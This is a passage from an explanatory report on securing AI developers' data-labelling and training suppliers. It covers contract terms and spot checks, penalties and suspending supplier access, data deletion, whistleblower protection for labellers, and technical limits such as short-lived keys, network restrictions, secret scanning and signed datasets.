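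A supplier may also sign a contract that it cannot fulfil. *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM) Version 1.0* (Williams, Migues and colleagues, 2024) lists 73 security tasks drawn from existing standards and the practices of nine leading organisations. None of the organisations surveyed carried out all 73. The data date from 2022 and 2023, but a labelling firm with a dozen employees is unlikely to do better today. OpenAI, for example, asks its general suppliers for round-the-clock video surveillance wherever they keep its data. A small firm might agree to this without providing it, hoping not to be inspected.

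A developer should ask suppliers for fewer things and test whether they do them. It can request last Tuesday's log entries, try to open a project link without signing in, or plant a harmless key in a task and see whether the supplier reports it. These checks show more than a security certificate or a self-assessment like the one MORSE got wrong by 246 points. They can't prove that a supplier reports everything, but if it fails to report the planted key, the developer can learn of the weakness before a thief exploits it.

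Withholding new work from a supplier is the easiest penalty to apply. Microsoft can mark a supplier "Red", or non-compliant, for failing to answer requests about an incident. Its purchasing software then blocks new orders that involve Microsoft's data, which costs the supplier money at once, without a lawsuit.

The developer also needs the right to cut the supplier's connection before discussing it, as Notion did. Google can suspend a supplier's access immediately, but only after reasonably determining that the supplier has broken its terms or the law, or has obstructed a remedy. After a break-in, that determination could take days. An unexplained alert should be enough to suspend access, and the developer should pay for idle time if the alarm proves false. Meta's pause left Mercor's contractors unable to record paid hours, so the contract should say that the payment for idle time goes to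 the workers.

Suppliers should delete data at the end of each project rather than the end of the contract. OpenAI's 2023 terms require suppliers to certify that they have deleted the data, including their subcontractors' copies. Under its professional services terms, firms keep confidential data for seven years by default, with separate rules for customers' data. Seven years may suit invoices, but it would be a bad default for labelling instructions. The firm may also close before then, and Sama is already winding down.

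### Workers who report

OpenAI's supplier code partly protects the workers who often see a leak first. Suppliers must open their reporting channels to subcontracted and platform workers, may not discourage anyone from reporting directly to OpenAI, and may not retaliate against workers who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also runs a website that accepts anonymous reports. A labeller who found iRobot-style screenshots in a chat group could use it if she knew the pictures came from an OpenAI project, but someone in Katya's position, whose managers spoke only of "the client", would not know that.

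The project-number address would solve this too if the supplier showed it on every task page. The contract should also require each worker's confidentiality agreement to include this sentence: "You may report exposed project material to this address, and you will not lose pay or work for doing so."

The developer should make a promise too, because the code restrains suppliers but does not stop OpenAI from ending a contract after workers speak up. Workers at other firms saw what happened at Sama after its workers did, whatever Meta's reasons were. A developer could agree to pay the affected workers for a fixed notice period if it ends a contract within six months of a worker's report. This would be expensive for a project with a thousand labellers, but it would give them a much better reason to believe the promise.

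### Limits on what a supplier can open

Contract terms work better when there is less to steal, and a developer can set many technical limits without the supplier's agreement. These limits matter most to a start-up that has to accept Fireworks's standard terms, like its 10,000 other customers.

A supplier's keys should give access to as little data as possible, for as short a time as possible. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes "just-in-time" access, which is granted for a particular task and withdrawn when the task ends, so the supplier's programs hold no working key between tasks. If Uber's supplier had needed a new key for each day's batch of, say, 500 licences, one stolen key would have exposed 500 people instead of 149,346. An intruder on the supplier's machines might have requested more keys, but each request would have left a record and given Uber another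 chance to notice.

Network limits make a key work only from agreed machines. After its break-in, Cursor extended such limits across its service providers where it could, so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere. These limits would not have stopped an intruder working from inside Fireworks, so the developer still needs alerts for unusual volumes.

Cursor's read-only key did so much damage because the files it gave access to contained other keys. Cursor has since expanded its automatic searches for secrets to more of its internal data. A developer should run such a search before it sends anything out, then delete any key it finds from the file and replace the key. Microsoft requires suppliers to record a secret as revoked as soon as they find it in their code. LiteLLM's staff listed a leaked key for cancellation but never cancelled it, so somebody must also try the old key to confirm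 that it no longer works.

Sending less data is harder in training than in labelling, because a labeller can work on one picture at a time while a training firm usually needs the whole collection. The developer can still remove names before sending the data and have the firm delete unfinished copies of the weights that it no longer needs. The developer can also forbid the supplier to put the data on development machines. OpenAI's general terms include this rule, which might have kept customers' files out of reach in Fireworks's second break-in.

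In their May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries recommended that organisations use digital signatures to authenticate trusted changes to data. If a supplier signs its files, a training firm can detect and reject a dataset that an intruder altered in transit, but the signature won't reveal labels that were deliberately falsified before signing.

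Google requires its larger outsourcing sites to have "clean rooms" for people who look at sensitive material. Staff may not bring phones, cameras or bags into these rooms. A rule like that would have made it much harder to photograph iRobot's pictures, but it doesn't help when gig workers work from home. Microsoft has suppliers check by voice and appearance that the person who starts work is the one they interviewed. This would catch a stand-in on the first day but not someone who steals the worker's password later.

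A small developer that can negotiate only one clause should probably ask to be told within 24 hours whenever one of its keys may be exposed, since it can cancel a key within minutes.
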